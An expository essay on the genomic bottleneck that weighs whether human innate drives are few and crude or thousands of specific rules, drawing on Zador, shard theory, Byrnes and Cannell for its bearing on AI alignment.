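# What the genomic bottleneck implies for how simple innate drives must be

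## The argument from genome size to simple drives

Everything innate about a brain must be passed on through a genome much smaller than a full list of the brain's connections. This limit is called the genomic bottleneck. A human inherits about three billion letters of DNA and grows a brain with a hundred trillion or more synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Biologists have long used this mismatch to reason about how brains develop. More recently, some researchers who work on giving artificial intelligence systems good goals have applied it to motivation. They argue that a genome this small cannot contain an adult human's goals in detail, so natural selection must have produced a compact set of basic rewards and learning tendencies from which adult goals grow through experience.

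Engineers find the conclusion attractive because they might be able to copy something compact. But it combines three claims: that the innate specification is short, that someone could easily find or copy it, and that it suffices for human-like values. Some of these can be true while others are false. A twelve-character password, for example, is short but hard to guess.

### The size of the genome and of the brain's wiring

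Ensembl, a public genome database, gives the length of the reference human genome as 3,099,750,718 base pairs, with 19,878 coding genes. Each base pair is one of four possibilities, so recording it takes two bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no choice). The whole sequence therefore takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. *On the length, weight and GC content of the human genome* (Piovesan, Pelleri and colleagues, 2019) gives nearly the same length, 3.088 billion base pairs, based on one copy of each chromosome. Most cells carry two sets of chromosomes, or about 6.3 billion base pairs, but the second set largely repeats the first. Piovesan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20 million bases of variation in a typical person's double set, which is about 0.3 per cent of the total.

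Popular discussion often puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, about four times its actual size of 775 megabytes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used the larger figure in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview with a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind. The error probably comes from the standard file format for genome sequences, FASTA. *Data compression for sequencing data* explains that FASTA is plain text, which uses eight bits per letter although two are enough, so three billion letters fill three gigabytes. The UCSC Genome Browser, a public repository, also offers the sequence at two bits per letter. That file is 797 megabytes, slightly more than 775 because it includes alternate versions of some regions.

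The usual estimate of how much information it takes to list the brain's connections comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*. He took 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection means picking out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The whole list needs about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or some 460 terabytes. Zador put the genome's shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, but dividing his list by the genome's 6.2 billion bits gives a factor of about 600,000, slightly under six orders.

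Nobody knows precisely how many neurons or synapses the human brain has. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) questioned the popular figure of 86 billion neurons, and *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defended it. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) used ranges from the literature of 30 to 138 billion neurons and 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron, and calculated that a record of only which neuron connects to which would fill between 0.14 and 29 petabytes. Even the smallest total is about 180,000 times the size of the genome, so the argument holds for any of these counts. It would also hold if the genome were mistakenly taken to be 3 gigabytes.

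The comparison shows that the genome does not list the brain's connections, but not that an adult brain holds 600,000 times as much meaningful content as the genome. Some of the wiring follows from rules, and some of it is noise. An explicit list can be vastly longer than a thing's description length, which is the number of bits in its shortest specification in a stated language. In Zador's example of a nervous system wired like a grid, the list of connections grows with every neuron, but a single rule specifies them all: each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours.

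The genome's 775 megabytes are only an upper limit on the information it can hold. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* argues that current science cannot measure what people intuitively mean by the information in a genome.

### What Zador used the bottleneck to explain

The roundworm *C. elegans* doesn't face this problem, because it has so few neurons that its genome could hold a complete wiring table. The wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. The worm's figures come from *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Zador co-authored. The human column uses Zador's counts and the genome length above.

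| | *C. elegans* | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | about 10¹¹ |
| Synapses | about 7,000 | about 10¹⁴ |
| Capacity of the genome | about 2 × 10⁸ bits | about 6 × 10⁹ bits |
| Explicit wiring list | about 10⁵ bits, times a small factor for connection strengths | about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits |

The human genome is only about thirty times the size of the worm's. Zador concluded that the genome of an animal with a large brain must contain rules for wiring, which development turns into circuits.

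Zador argued that animals function too early in life to owe their competence to a powerful general learning algorithm, a common belief among builders of artificial neural networks. A colt walks within hours, and spiders hunt from birth. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of quite different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador took such cases as evidence that much of animal behaviour is innate, and he used the bottleneck to explain what form the innate part must take.

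Zador's examples, if anything, suggest that there are many innate drives, and he did not argue that there are few. Blood attracts sharks, the smell of fox urine repels rats, and a looming shape overhead sets off a defensive response in mice. Each is a specific innate reaction to a specific thing, so a reader could cite these examples to defend a large stock of innate motivation. Zador also treated genome size as variable. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as the human one, so a larger human genome was possible, and he suggested that a small one may be an advantage because it favours general wiring rules over overfitted detail.

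### From wiring to motivation

We need a few terms to get from wiring to motivation, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a forty-year-old woman cares about a friend, Nora, whom she met at school. She worries when Nora is ill and would drive through the night to help her.

Her care for Nora is a learned value, meaning one she acquired through experience. An innate drive is a want or aversion that the genome builds in, such as thirst or the avoidance of pain. Here the relevant drive might be a want for company, or pleasure at a smile. The reward function is the rule that turns her situation into a signal of good or bad, which she learns from, and each innate drive is one component of that function. When Nora laughed at her joke in the schoolyard, the reward was the "good" signal that followed, and it made her more likely to seek Nora out the next day.

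A learning bias is an innate feature of a learner, other than reward, that makes some things easier to learn or more likely to be learned. Zador notes that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces at first sight. Such circuitry would help a child pick Nora out of a full classroom, although it contains no picture of her. The ability to distinguish faces is a learning bias, but a preference for looking at them already resembles a drive, so the two categories are not perfectly separate.

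With these terms in hand, the argument runs in three steps:

1. The genome cannot list adult values one by one.
2. So what the genome specifies about motivation is short.
3. So a short specification, together with learning, is enough for human-like values.

Patel argued briefly to Marblestone that if evolution found reward functions that help an animal learn, it makes sense that so little DNA can build an intelligence. In the programming language Python, he said, a reward function is "literally a line", and a thousand such lines take up hardly any space. Marblestone agreed, and added that such rules apply more widely than their length suggests because the learning parts of the brain generalise from them. For example, someone with an innate flinch at small skittering things comes to shudder at the word "spider".

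**Step 1** is true of Nora because none of the woman's ancestors ever met Nora, and a genome as large as the lungfish's would not change that. But evolution had ample time to respond to things that recur in every generation, such as kin, rivals and death. The genome also had room to list them, since ten thousand one-line entries in plain text take up about a megabyte. The difficulty is making an entry work. DNA has no reader who already has the concepts, as a line of English does, so it has to build a circuit that responds to the right thing. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, calls this obstacle information inaccessibility. He bases his case for simple innate machinery on it, and hardly at all on the number of base pairs.

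**Step 2** follows only if "short" means "short compared with a list of all the connections in an adult brain". Anything that fits in 775 megabytes is short by that standard, but 775 megabytes of English text would fill more than a thousand long novels. People who use the argument usually want to conclude that the drives would fit on a page or in a small program, and that does not follow from the impossibility of listing values one by one. A genome with no entry for Nora could still contain separate rules for returning favours, for attachment to the children one grew up with, for anger at cheats and for distress at a companion's pain, and together these rules could be long.

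A small genome can also carry quite specific content. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a large artificial network on a task and used a much smaller network as its "genome". The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of their connection, so a few parameters can generate the whole large network. The researchers alternated between training the large network on the task and training the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. With a genome 322 times smaller than the network it generated, the large network recognised handwritten digits with 94 per cent accuracy before any further training, compared with about 98 per cent for a fully trained network. At 1,038-fold compression, accuracy fell to 79 per cent. On the video game BeamRider, performance before further training stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

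The digit network's bottleneck passed on knowledge of digits. When the researchers switched to pictures of clothing, the inherited wiring gave no benefit and slowed learning somewhat. But in a deeper network trained on colour photographs, the compressed early layers helped with a new task, so compression can also yield general content. These are artificial networks, and compression by a factor of a few thousand falls well short of the gap in the human case. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a small genome allows only generic drives.

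The same paper has a formula that makes clear what a stronger version of step 2 would need. Shuvaev and colleagues describe the ideal genome G as the one that minimises

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀ is the error that the newly built network makes before any training, H is the complexity of the genome, and γ is the price of complexity. A compact genome wins when complexity is expensive or when extra detail buys little. Whether either condition holds for human motivation is an empirical question. An innate rule about whom to trust might repay its cost many times over, in which case selection would have kept it, and the rule after it as well.

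**Step 3** depends on things outside the specification. One of Zador's examples of a simple rule with an interesting result is to find, given the rules of Go, the network that plays Go as well as possible. The instruction fits on one line and the result can beat any human player, but only because the rules of the game, the search procedure and a great deal of computation come from elsewhere. A drive for company is also short, and its results depend on the learner that receives the signal and the world in which that learner grows up.

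The learner matters because, as Zador points out, no completely general-purpose learning algorithm can exist; every learner is restricted in what it can learn. A creature that wants company but cannot tell individuals apart may develop a taste for crowds. The woman's attachment to Nora needs a brain that can recognise one person across years and changes of appearance, and can represent what Nora wants. Some of that ability rests on learning biases, which also have to pass through the genome, so a short reward function does not guarantee a short innate specification overall. The world matters too, because a child who never meets other children will not make a school friend, whatever her drives. Most people do grow up among others and come to care about some of them, which shows that the human combination of rewards, biases and upbringing works, but not that the rewards would work alone or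 in a different kind of learner.

### Three views on how much is innate

Researchers who accept the numbers still disagree about what they imply for motivation. Turner and others hold that a few crude rewards, such as one from a hardwired detector of cute faces, are enough, because a general learner develops the rest of its motivations from ordinary human experience. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose model Marblestone was explaining to Patel, holds that innate drives require thousands of specific rules. In his model, these rules reside in a "steering subsystem", chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and guide a separate "learning subsystem". Critics who draw on evolutionary psychology and behaviour genetics hold that genes specify much of human motivation in detail, including many of the differences between people's values.

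## The view that a few crude rewards are enough

### Cannell's argument from the genome's budget

Much of the human genome specifies the chemistry of cells and the organs other than the brain, and most of the share that goes to the brain describes how neurons, synapses and signalling chemicals work. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell (2015) argued that this left evolution little room for mental content. Like Zador, he held that the genome of a large-brained animal has to rely on wiring rules. In his account, the genome specifies connections between whole modules, and each module grows by repeating a simple pattern. The primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, but Cannell saw no reason to think it needs more genetic code than any other module.

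Cannell added two reasons for evolution to keep the code short. Every extra bit takes energy each time a cell copies its DNA, and short solutions are exponentially easier to find. But an animal benefits greatly from being born with an ability that is useful almost everywhere. He thought the balance strongly favoured learning, but admitted that these factors are hard to quantify. The formula from Shuvaev and colleagues describes much the same trade-off.

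Cannell called a brain that starts out nearly empty a universal learning machine. It has a learning algorithm, an initial reward function, and a prior, or starting assumptions that make some models of the world more likely than others. Taste is an example of how he expected these parts to work together. Babies are born with basic taste detectors and a very simple ranking of tastes. Feedback from digestion and general health then revises the ranking, and some people grow up to enjoy coffee and beer. Cannell thought fear develops similarly from a simple early version.

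Cannell's best evidence was an experiment from 2000, in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. This region then developed the edge-detecting features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal. Cannell also pointed to blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening for echoes, and who process these sounds largely in "visual" cortex. A commenter objected that brain regions specialise in much the same way in everyone, and that damage to one region can cause a specific disability such as face blindness. Cannell replied that damage to part of a general-purpose machine also destroys whatever that part has learned, and that the rewiring evidence was decisive against specialised innate circuits, "at least for the cortex".

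The evidence is mostly about the cortex. The surgeons rerouted a sensory input but left alone the circuits that reward a ferret for eating or make it flee. Their result is therefore informative about how a ferret learns to see, but tells us little about how many innate drives it has.

Cannell also claimed that 99.999 per cent of the information in an adult mind comes from culture. He gave no calculation, and even if the figure is right, the remainder could include many innate drives. If an adult mind held 77.5 terabytes of information, the remaining 0.001 per cent would be 775 megabytes, the size of the entire genome. Cannell called the learning and reward machinery "somewhat complicated" and thought that most of the genome's complexity went into specifying it. His argument is better evidence for little innate knowledge than for few innate drives.

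### How shard theory gets from rewards to values

Cannell said little about how a simple reward could turn into something like loyalty to a friend. The AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a mechanism called shard theory, which they and colleagues developed in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. The theory holds that human values consist of shards, which are influences on a person's decisions that become active in particular contexts. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 appraisal, quotes Pope and Turner's description of values as "sets of contextually activated heuristics", or rules of thumb. They contrasted this with a complicated set of drives written in the genes.

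In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Pope described the theory's assumptions about the brain. It assumes that the genome lays out the regions of the cortex, but that this layout contains very little information about how to behave. It also assumes that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and learns from its mistakes, which machine learning researchers call self-supervised learning. The last assumption is that the brain also learns from rewards, which come from simple innate circuits that respond to things like sugar or a smiling face.

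Pope doesn't think people are blank slates. He expects genes to account for about half of the variation in most traits, mainly by adjusting the reward circuits. Critics doubt that such adjustments can explain the heritability of traits like religiosity. Pope also allows for learning biases, such as infants' tendency to look at face-like shapes.

For example, a three-year-old boy might have an innate circuit that issues a reward when he is hungry and tastes sugar. The circuit contains no information about shops or people.

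1. His mother takes him into a corner shop, where the owner, Mrs Adeyemi, holds out a sweet. He grabs it and eats it, and the circuit issues a reward. His brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the sugar, such as reaching for a bright wrapper. Working out which thoughts and actions to strengthen is known as credit assignment.
2. The next time he sees a bright wrapper, he reaches for it. This is a small shard, and it has no effect on him when there are no wrappers around.
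3. Meanwhile, he has been learning to predict his surroundings, with or without rewards, and he knows that the shop comes just after the post box. One day he tugs his mother's hand at the post box and ends up with a sweet. The reward strengthens the tug and the thought of the shop that prompted it, so the shard now affects him when no sweets are in sight.
4. A bell rings whenever the shop door opens. Because it reliably comes before sugar, the bell becomes rewarding in itself, just as a sound does for a dog that hears it before every treat. The boy can now learn from the bell even on days when he gets no sweet.
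5. Mrs Adeyemi's face and voice also come before the sweets, and her smile triggers a separate innate reward. His brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the idea of telling her a joke. After a few years he has a shard concerned with her, which might affect him when he hears that she is ill.

The last step is based on an example about a friend's smile in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher.

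As a teenager, the boy may still visit Mrs Adeyemi even if he has lost his taste for sweets. Pope calls reward the "chisel" that shapes a person's values, and people don't necessarily value reward itself. The boy's shards affect which plans he considers and which he prefers, and none of them needs to aim to maximize reward. Proponents use this to explain why most people would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure but killed someone they loved.

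The fifth step is the hardest for the theory to explain. A reward for sugar explains why the boy seeks out Mrs Adeyemi, but it would explain equally well why he seeks out a vending machine. The reward for smiles gives him a reason to want her company, but it is less clear why he should want her to be well after she moves away, when he will never see her smile again. Perhaps his shard generalises that far. If it doesn't, proponents can add another innate reward, such as one for signs of relief in others, but every addition makes the specification longer and less crude.

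The boy's surroundings also shape much of what he comes to value. Proponents point out that someone whose sugar circuit only ever responded to lollipops would come to like lollipops, and the same goes for chocolate. They would expect a person to like even electrical stimulation of the taste buds if nothing else had ever triggered the circuit. So the same short reward function can produce quite different values, and anyone who copied it would also need to know which experiences to supply.

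### Turner's argument that genes cannot reach learned concepts

Turner argues that genes can't directly reward a child for thinking about helping a friend, which would have let evolution avoid this roundabout process. He starts from a similar problem in engineering. Suppose developers want to build an AI system that values trees. They plan to let it learn about the world and to add a rule that counts how many trees it believes there are. Even if the system will eventually learn a concept of "tree" much like ours, the developers don't know before training which parts of the network will encode it, or how, so they can't write the rule in advance.

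Genes are in the same position with the concept of death. The concept forms years after the genes have laid down the basic circuits, probably in the cortex, which Turner believes starts out mostly random. He notes that even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person. A gene that helps build a "fear of death" circuit therefore has no fixed place to connect it to.

Turner claims only that genes can't hardwire a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and stays silent otherwise. Genes do help to produce the whole adult brain, including its thoughts about death, just as programmers indirectly produce everything in a network by writing its training code. But the programmers can't tell from that code where in the network the concept of a tree has ended up.

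The senses are different because their signals arrive at predictable places. Genes can connect a detector for cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the retina, and the detector can then trigger a reward. Turner doesn't object to circuits like this, but he rules out innate detectors for whether someone is thinking about family, seeking power, considering an affair or facing a person of higher status. He also applies the argument to biases such as the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it. He thinks genes can't directly detect that a person perceives a sunk cost, so the bias must have some other origin.

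This argument is about locating the right neurons and has almost nothing to do with storage. At Zador's 37 bits per neuron, a list of a thousand neurons would take up less than five kilobytes. But no list written before birth could be correct, because the neurons that will encode "death" have not yet taken on that role and will differ from person to person. A genome a million times larger would have the same problem. Turner adds that human values could be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex doesn't learn from scratch, although he thinks that it does and that this makes the argument cleaner.

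So the genomic bottleneck and information inaccessibility are independent reasons for expecting simple innate machinery. They also limit different things. Turner calls this machinery simple compared with, say, a hardwired detector of high status, just as the code for a machine learning experiment is simple compared with the network it trains. His argument restricts what can trigger an innate drive, but not how many drives there are. Genes could attach separate reactions to a baby's cry, the smell of rot, a snake-like shape and many other sensory patterns without needing access to any learned concept.

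### Blind people, the trilemma and Turner's confidence

Turner considered whether genes might get around the problem if learned concepts form in predictable places. Edge detectors develop in one area and shape detectors in another, and the concept of a person might always develop at roughly the same position relative to both. Genes could then wire a circuit to that position.

Turner answered that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person should be somewhere else in the brain. The circuit would read from the wrong place, and blind people would lack whatever concern for others it normally produces. But blind people do care about others. He concluded that such a circuit either contributes little to human concern for others or, more likely, doesn't exist.

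This argument depends on a claim about anatomy that could be wrong. Blind people who navigate by echoes use "visual" cortex for a new purpose, but this doesn't show that their concept of a person has moved, since it may be in a region that blindness barely affects. Evolution could also have produced several circuits, so that one linked to voices makes up for the loss of one linked to sight. Turner acknowledged that checking a location is only one possible way to detect a concept. Others have since proposed indirect methods, in which an innate detector of something simple helps the brain find the concept as it forms.

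Turner summarised the possibilities as a trilemma, in which at least one of these must be true:

- Information inaccessibility is a problem that AI developers can overcome, and the genome overcame it.
- The genome overcame it in some way that AI developers can't copy.
- The genome can't directly address the vast majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

He believes the last of these, and he thinks it would be enormous news for AI alignment. If people come to care about their families without any innate detector for thoughts of family, developers may be able to build an AI that cares about people without first locating its concept of a person. It would be equally big news if the genome had overcome the problem in a way that developers could copy, because they could use the same method to make a system value trees. Someone could accept that genes have no direct access to the concept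 of family and still think they influence feelings about family strongly and specifically by indirect means.

Turner initially put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at under 4 per cent. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he raised his estimate of the chance that the genome accesses "several interesting mental events" from 4 per cent to 8. In late August 2022 he lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s debate about animal instinct. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had attributed the pecking of newly hatched chicks to innate forces. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that pecking can develop out of the chick's movements inside the egg, and that calling it innate does not explain how it develops.

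Lehrman's objection is a good reason to ask how an apparently innate behaviour develops. But it seems a weak reason to become more confident about inaccessibility, because pecking is a movement and doesn't require genes to find a concept in the brain. The percentages are best read as one researcher's judgement about access alone. Turner could be right about access even if shard theory is wrong about how values form.

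### Why proponents find human development encouraging

Proponents of shard theory reject a common view among people who worry about advanced AI, that human values are a single, extremely complicated objective that developers would have to copy almost perfectly. On that view, a system that pursued a slightly wrong version could ruin the future. Proponents of shard theory ask you to imagine a version of yourself who grew up with the innate rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped, and who likes spiders about as much as you like rabbits. They think the two of you would mostly get along. You could agree to fill one part of the galaxy with rabbits and another with spiders, and neither of you would want to fill all of it with one thing.

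They take this to mean that human values seem complex because many fairly simple shards, each concerned with something different, bargain with one another. The resulting values should then stay much the same if the strength of each shard changes moderately. If so, developers wouldn't need to copy the human reward function exactly.

The thought experiment makes this plausible for the mild change it describes. Your counterpart still has the usual human rewards for company, smiles and affection, which probably make an agreement possible. A person who grew up with the rewards for other people's smiles and screams swapped would be a much harder test. The reward function may tolerate large errors in some parts and almost none in others, and the spider example doesn't show which parts are which.

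Pope has another reason for wanting to imitate human development, which he explains by comparing values to a painting. A photograph copies the painting's colours more exactly, but a copy painted by hand also reproduces, at least partly, the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. Painting a copy is therefore safer for anyone who doesn't know which features matter. Since nobody has a full list of what matters in human values, Pope would rather recreate the process that produces them than try to write them down.

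This only makes sense if developers can recreate the relevant parts of the process. Pope is optimistic because he thinks brains and current AI systems closely resemble each other. Both learn mostly by prediction, with some guidance from rewards, and researchers can predict recordings from the brain's language areas by applying a simple linear formula to a language model's internal activity. Pope agreed that some parts would turn out quite different because brains and AI systems learn from different data, but he thought that different kinds of data lead to surprisingly similar internal structures. Cannell also put most of the emphasis on experience. He proposed raising AI systems in simulated worlds, but conceded that developers would still have to work out how humans acquire values.

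A common objection is that humans are poor evidence about AI because no human has ever been superintelligent. Proponents of using human evidence reply that the aerodynamic principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft, which can carry far more than any bird. Similarly, whatever makes people care about each other might work in a much more capable mind, and proponents think nobody can rule this out without understanding the mechanism. The comparison shows that the objection isn't conclusive, but engineers had to understand aerodynamics before they could build those aircraft.

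Pope, who later made a related case with Belrose that AI is easy to control, finds his most direct evidence in people whose brains develop unusually. Blind people have values much like everyone else's, although they learn from very different sensory data and evolution probably never adapted human learning to blindness. Some people have had only one brain hemisphere since shortly after birth, and Pope says their behaviour is almost indistinguishable from other people's. He concludes that it is "weirdly easy to learn morality" from quite varied data. But a blind child still inherits the human rewards for food, touch and company, and usually grows up in a human family. These cases suggest that human values can survive large changes in sensory data and in the amount of cortex, as long as the rewards stay roughly the same. AI developers have to supply the rewards themselves, and these cases don't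 show how large an error in those rewards would be tolerable.

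## The view that drives take thousands of specific rules

Blind children inherit much the same innate rewards as other children, so it matters how many of those rewards there are. Steven Byrnes thinks there are a great many. He agrees with Turner and Pope that the cortex starts out without useful content and that genes can't point to learned concepts, and Turner has acknowledged that much of shard theory's neuroscience comes from Byrnes. But Byrnes thinks the innate reward circuitry is intricate in its own way rather than "crude", and he guesses that writing it out would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, a program sketched in ordinary words.

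### Two subsystems

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch, meaning they start with no useful content and acquire it within a lifetime. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he argues that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Genes provide its learning algorithms and general layout, but its billions or trillions of adjustable settings start out random, so at first its output might only make the animal twitch.

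The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "steering subsystem". It is mostly hardwired and computes the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. It also runs some behaviour by itself. Byrnes uses this division to explain why squirrels and humans learn such different things with broadly similar learning machinery. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, and a human's might reward gaining status. He admits this is oversimplified, but the same thing happens in machine learning, where one algorithm can become good at either chess or Go depending on its rewards and data.

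Each subsystem processes sensory input separately. For vision, the learning subsystem uses the visual cortex and the steering subsystem uses the superior colliculus, a small structure in the brainstem. Taste and smell also have two separate pathways. David Linden, in *The Accidental Mind*, took this duplication as a sign of clumsy design, but Byrnes thinks a good engineer would include it too.

His example is a mouse that runs away when a dark blob expands in the upper part of its view, which often means a bird is diving at it. Genes can't build this reaction on top of the visual cortex, which learns its own catalogue of patterns, so Turner's problem of information inaccessibility applies even to an expanding dark blob. The reaction therefore needs a detector that develops in a predictable place. But no species could evolve a detector for the smell of one particular tree, so the learning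 subsystem needs access to the senses too.

These innate detectors lengthen the specification. An innate fear of heights needs a detector for heights, and Byrnes expects similar detectors for snakes, screams, nutritious food, good habitats and attractive mates.

The division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which newer and cleverer layers sit on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes agrees that it is wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. In his account, both subsystems are ancient. Even fruit flies send smell signals to two places, one for learning and one for innate responses. This is decent evidence for the general arrangement, but it doesn't show how many rules the human steering subsystem contains.

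### Business logic and the example of hunger

Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to what software engineers call "business logic", the parts of a program that carry out specific real-world requirements. His made-up example is a tax program that attaches two extra forms if a company is in California or Texas, and another if its ledger reaches $500,000. Nobody could work out these rules from a general principle, so a programmer has to write each one. Byrnes thinks the genome contains similar rules about which muscles to contract when vomiting, or when to get goosebumps.

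Animals could learn some of these rules, but few would survive learning about cliffs by falling off them. Other behaviours bring benefits only generations later, too late for the individual to learn from them. An animal also can't start learning from reward until something makes food rewarding and burns unpleasant.

Byrnes's most detailed example is a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus that helps control hunger. A hormone from the empty stomach excites these neurons, while hormones from fat cells and a recently fed gut quiet them. When they are active, the animal eats more, tolerates more pain, puts off reproduction, and probably spends less energy on keeping warm. Mice starved after researchers destroyed these neurons, but ate again when the researchers injected a substitute for one of the neurons' chemical signals into the brainstem. Byrnes says this is one of many dozens, or perhaps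 hundreds, of cell groups in the hypothalamus.

The following rules illustrate how many conditions a single drive can need. The hunger rule is loosely based on these findings, and the others on examples from Byrnes and Marblestone. The numbers are invented, and nobody has derived rules like these from a real brain.

```
hunger:
    need = 5
    if the stomach is empty, add 3 to need
    if food has just reached the gut, subtract 4
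    if fat stores are large, subtract 2
    if need is above 5:
        produce the feeling of hunger
        raise the reward for eating
        dull pain
        save energy on body heat
        lower sex drive

skittering things:
    if a small, dark shape appears suddenly
    and it moves fast towards the body:
        flinch
        issue a negative reward

play:
    if something pokes, tickles or startles the body
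    and there is no severe pain
    and there is no other sign of serious danger:
        laugh
        issue a reward

company:
    if there has been no voice, touch or face for hours:
        raise loneliness
        issue a negative reward in proportion to loneliness
    if a voice, touch or face returns
    and the body is not fleeing or fighting:
        issue a reward in proportion to loneliness
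        set loneliness to zero
```

These four drives take thirty lines, and the real ones would take more. The rule for company, for instance, uses the word "face" as if a face detector already existed. Byrnes cites evidence that the human superior colliculus has an innate one, but it responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and a full specification would have to describe how it detects them. The rule also can't use the word "friend", because the steering subsystem has no such concept. Any preference for friends over strangers has to come from learning or from further rules about simpler cues.

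### What kind of estimate "thousands of lines" is

Byrnes contrasts the thousands of lines for the reward circuitry with the millions or billions that he thinks it would take to describe everything an adult likes and wants. So the innate part might be a thousand to a million times shorter than that description and still be a long, complicated program.

These figures are Byrnes's order-of-magnitude guesses, based on how few genes humans have compared with synapses and on his reading about cell groups like the one for hunger. He also guesses, with low confidence, that the hypothalamus alone would take a few thousand lines of code. The number of genes is a good reason to doubt that the reward circuitry needs billions of lines, but it seems compatible with 500 or 50,000.

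The estimate also depends on what counts as a line. "If a face returns" is a single line only in a language that already has a word for faces. And the number of lines doesn't determine the number of drives. Five thousand lines could describe a hundred drives at fifty lines each, or five hundred drives at ten.

Even 5,000 lines of plain text would take up only a tiny part of the genome, although building a circuit may take much more information than describing it. So we probably can't tell from the size of the genome alone whether humans have a handful of drives or several hundred.

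### Byrnes and Cannell on which drives are innate

When Byrnes suggested thousands of lines to Cannell, Cannell said it "sounds reasonable". They disagree more about what those lines contain. Cannell thinks much of human motivation comes from a general drive for empowerment, meaning more options and more control over what happens next. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he derives the desires for power, knowledge, status and even fun from this drive. He makes an exception for sex, because animals that wanted only empowerment would never mate. Byrnes would add raising children and helping relatives to the exceptions.

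| Drive | Cannell | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual attraction | Innate, based on simple detectors for things like body shape and symmetry | Innate |
| Curiosity | Mostly innate, and closely connected to empowerment | Innate |
| Social status | Learned very early, as a way to gain control | Innate |
| Play fighting | Partly instinct, but mostly a result of empowerment and learning | Innate |
| Standing, walking and grasping | Learned through empowerment, perhaps with a slight innate bias | Probably a separate innate drive for each |
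| Liking certain landscapes | Probably not innate; people like views that give them information | Innate, based on simple visual cues |

Status matters most for human values. Cannell starts from the fact that babies can't control their own limbs. He thinks they have a general mechanism that learns to control whatever strongly affects their situation, whether that is the position of an arm or the mood of a parent. A child who learns to influence her parents' opinion of her is already on the way to caring about status.

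Byrnes objects that some people care much more about status than others, partly for genetic reasons. If people wanted status only because it is useful, he would expect them all to learn to want it. Cannell replied that genes can adjust general settings, such as the strength of curiosity relative to empowerment, and that a very curious child may end up less interested in status. In that case, heritability alone can't settle the question. Byrnes also points out that people feel envy or anger towards fictional characters, from whom they have nothing to gain. This is better evidence against conscious calculation than against learning, since a learned habit could produce these reactions too.

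Play fighting came up because Cannell had a young dog and cat that played a chasing game. He thought the cat had learned to avoid being pinned down because a pinned animal has few options. Byrnes replied that this doesn't explain why they play at all, when they could ignore each other or relax. Animals play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight, and the practice presumably helps them only when they are grown. Cannell conceded that at least one feature of the game, the way both animals avoid hurting each other, needs a more specific explanation.

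They had a similar argument about movement. Byrnes said that newborn bats constantly flap their wings while newborn humans don't flap their arms, although flapping is of no immediate use to either. Cannell attributed most of the difference to limb shape, and cited artificial agents that learn to walk only by trying to keep their options open, a drive called empowerment. Byrnes answered that human newborns make stepping movements long before they can walk, and that a learner with both a general drive and a few specific rewards should learn faster than one with the general drive alone. His reply seems right to me, because evolution may have added more specific help even if empowerment is enough to produce walking.

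Byrnes's case is weaker for landscapes. Choosing the wrong habitat can be fatal, so he expects animals to find some kinds of scenery innately pleasant. He had in mind a response to a low-resolution image. This is much simpler than an innate human liking for water and trees, which is how Cannell read him and which both of them reject. But Byrnes doesn't know what the response is and can't predict which pictures would trigger it. His version is therefore very hard to test, and allowing drives this vague makes a long list of them easy to defend.

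### Marblestone's training signals

Adam Marblestone reached a similar view from machine learning. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he writes that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have paid much less attention to training signals, which determine what a system learns to do. He proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specialised signals for different parts of the cortex. He told Patel that these signals switch on at different stages of development, providing a kind of curriculum.

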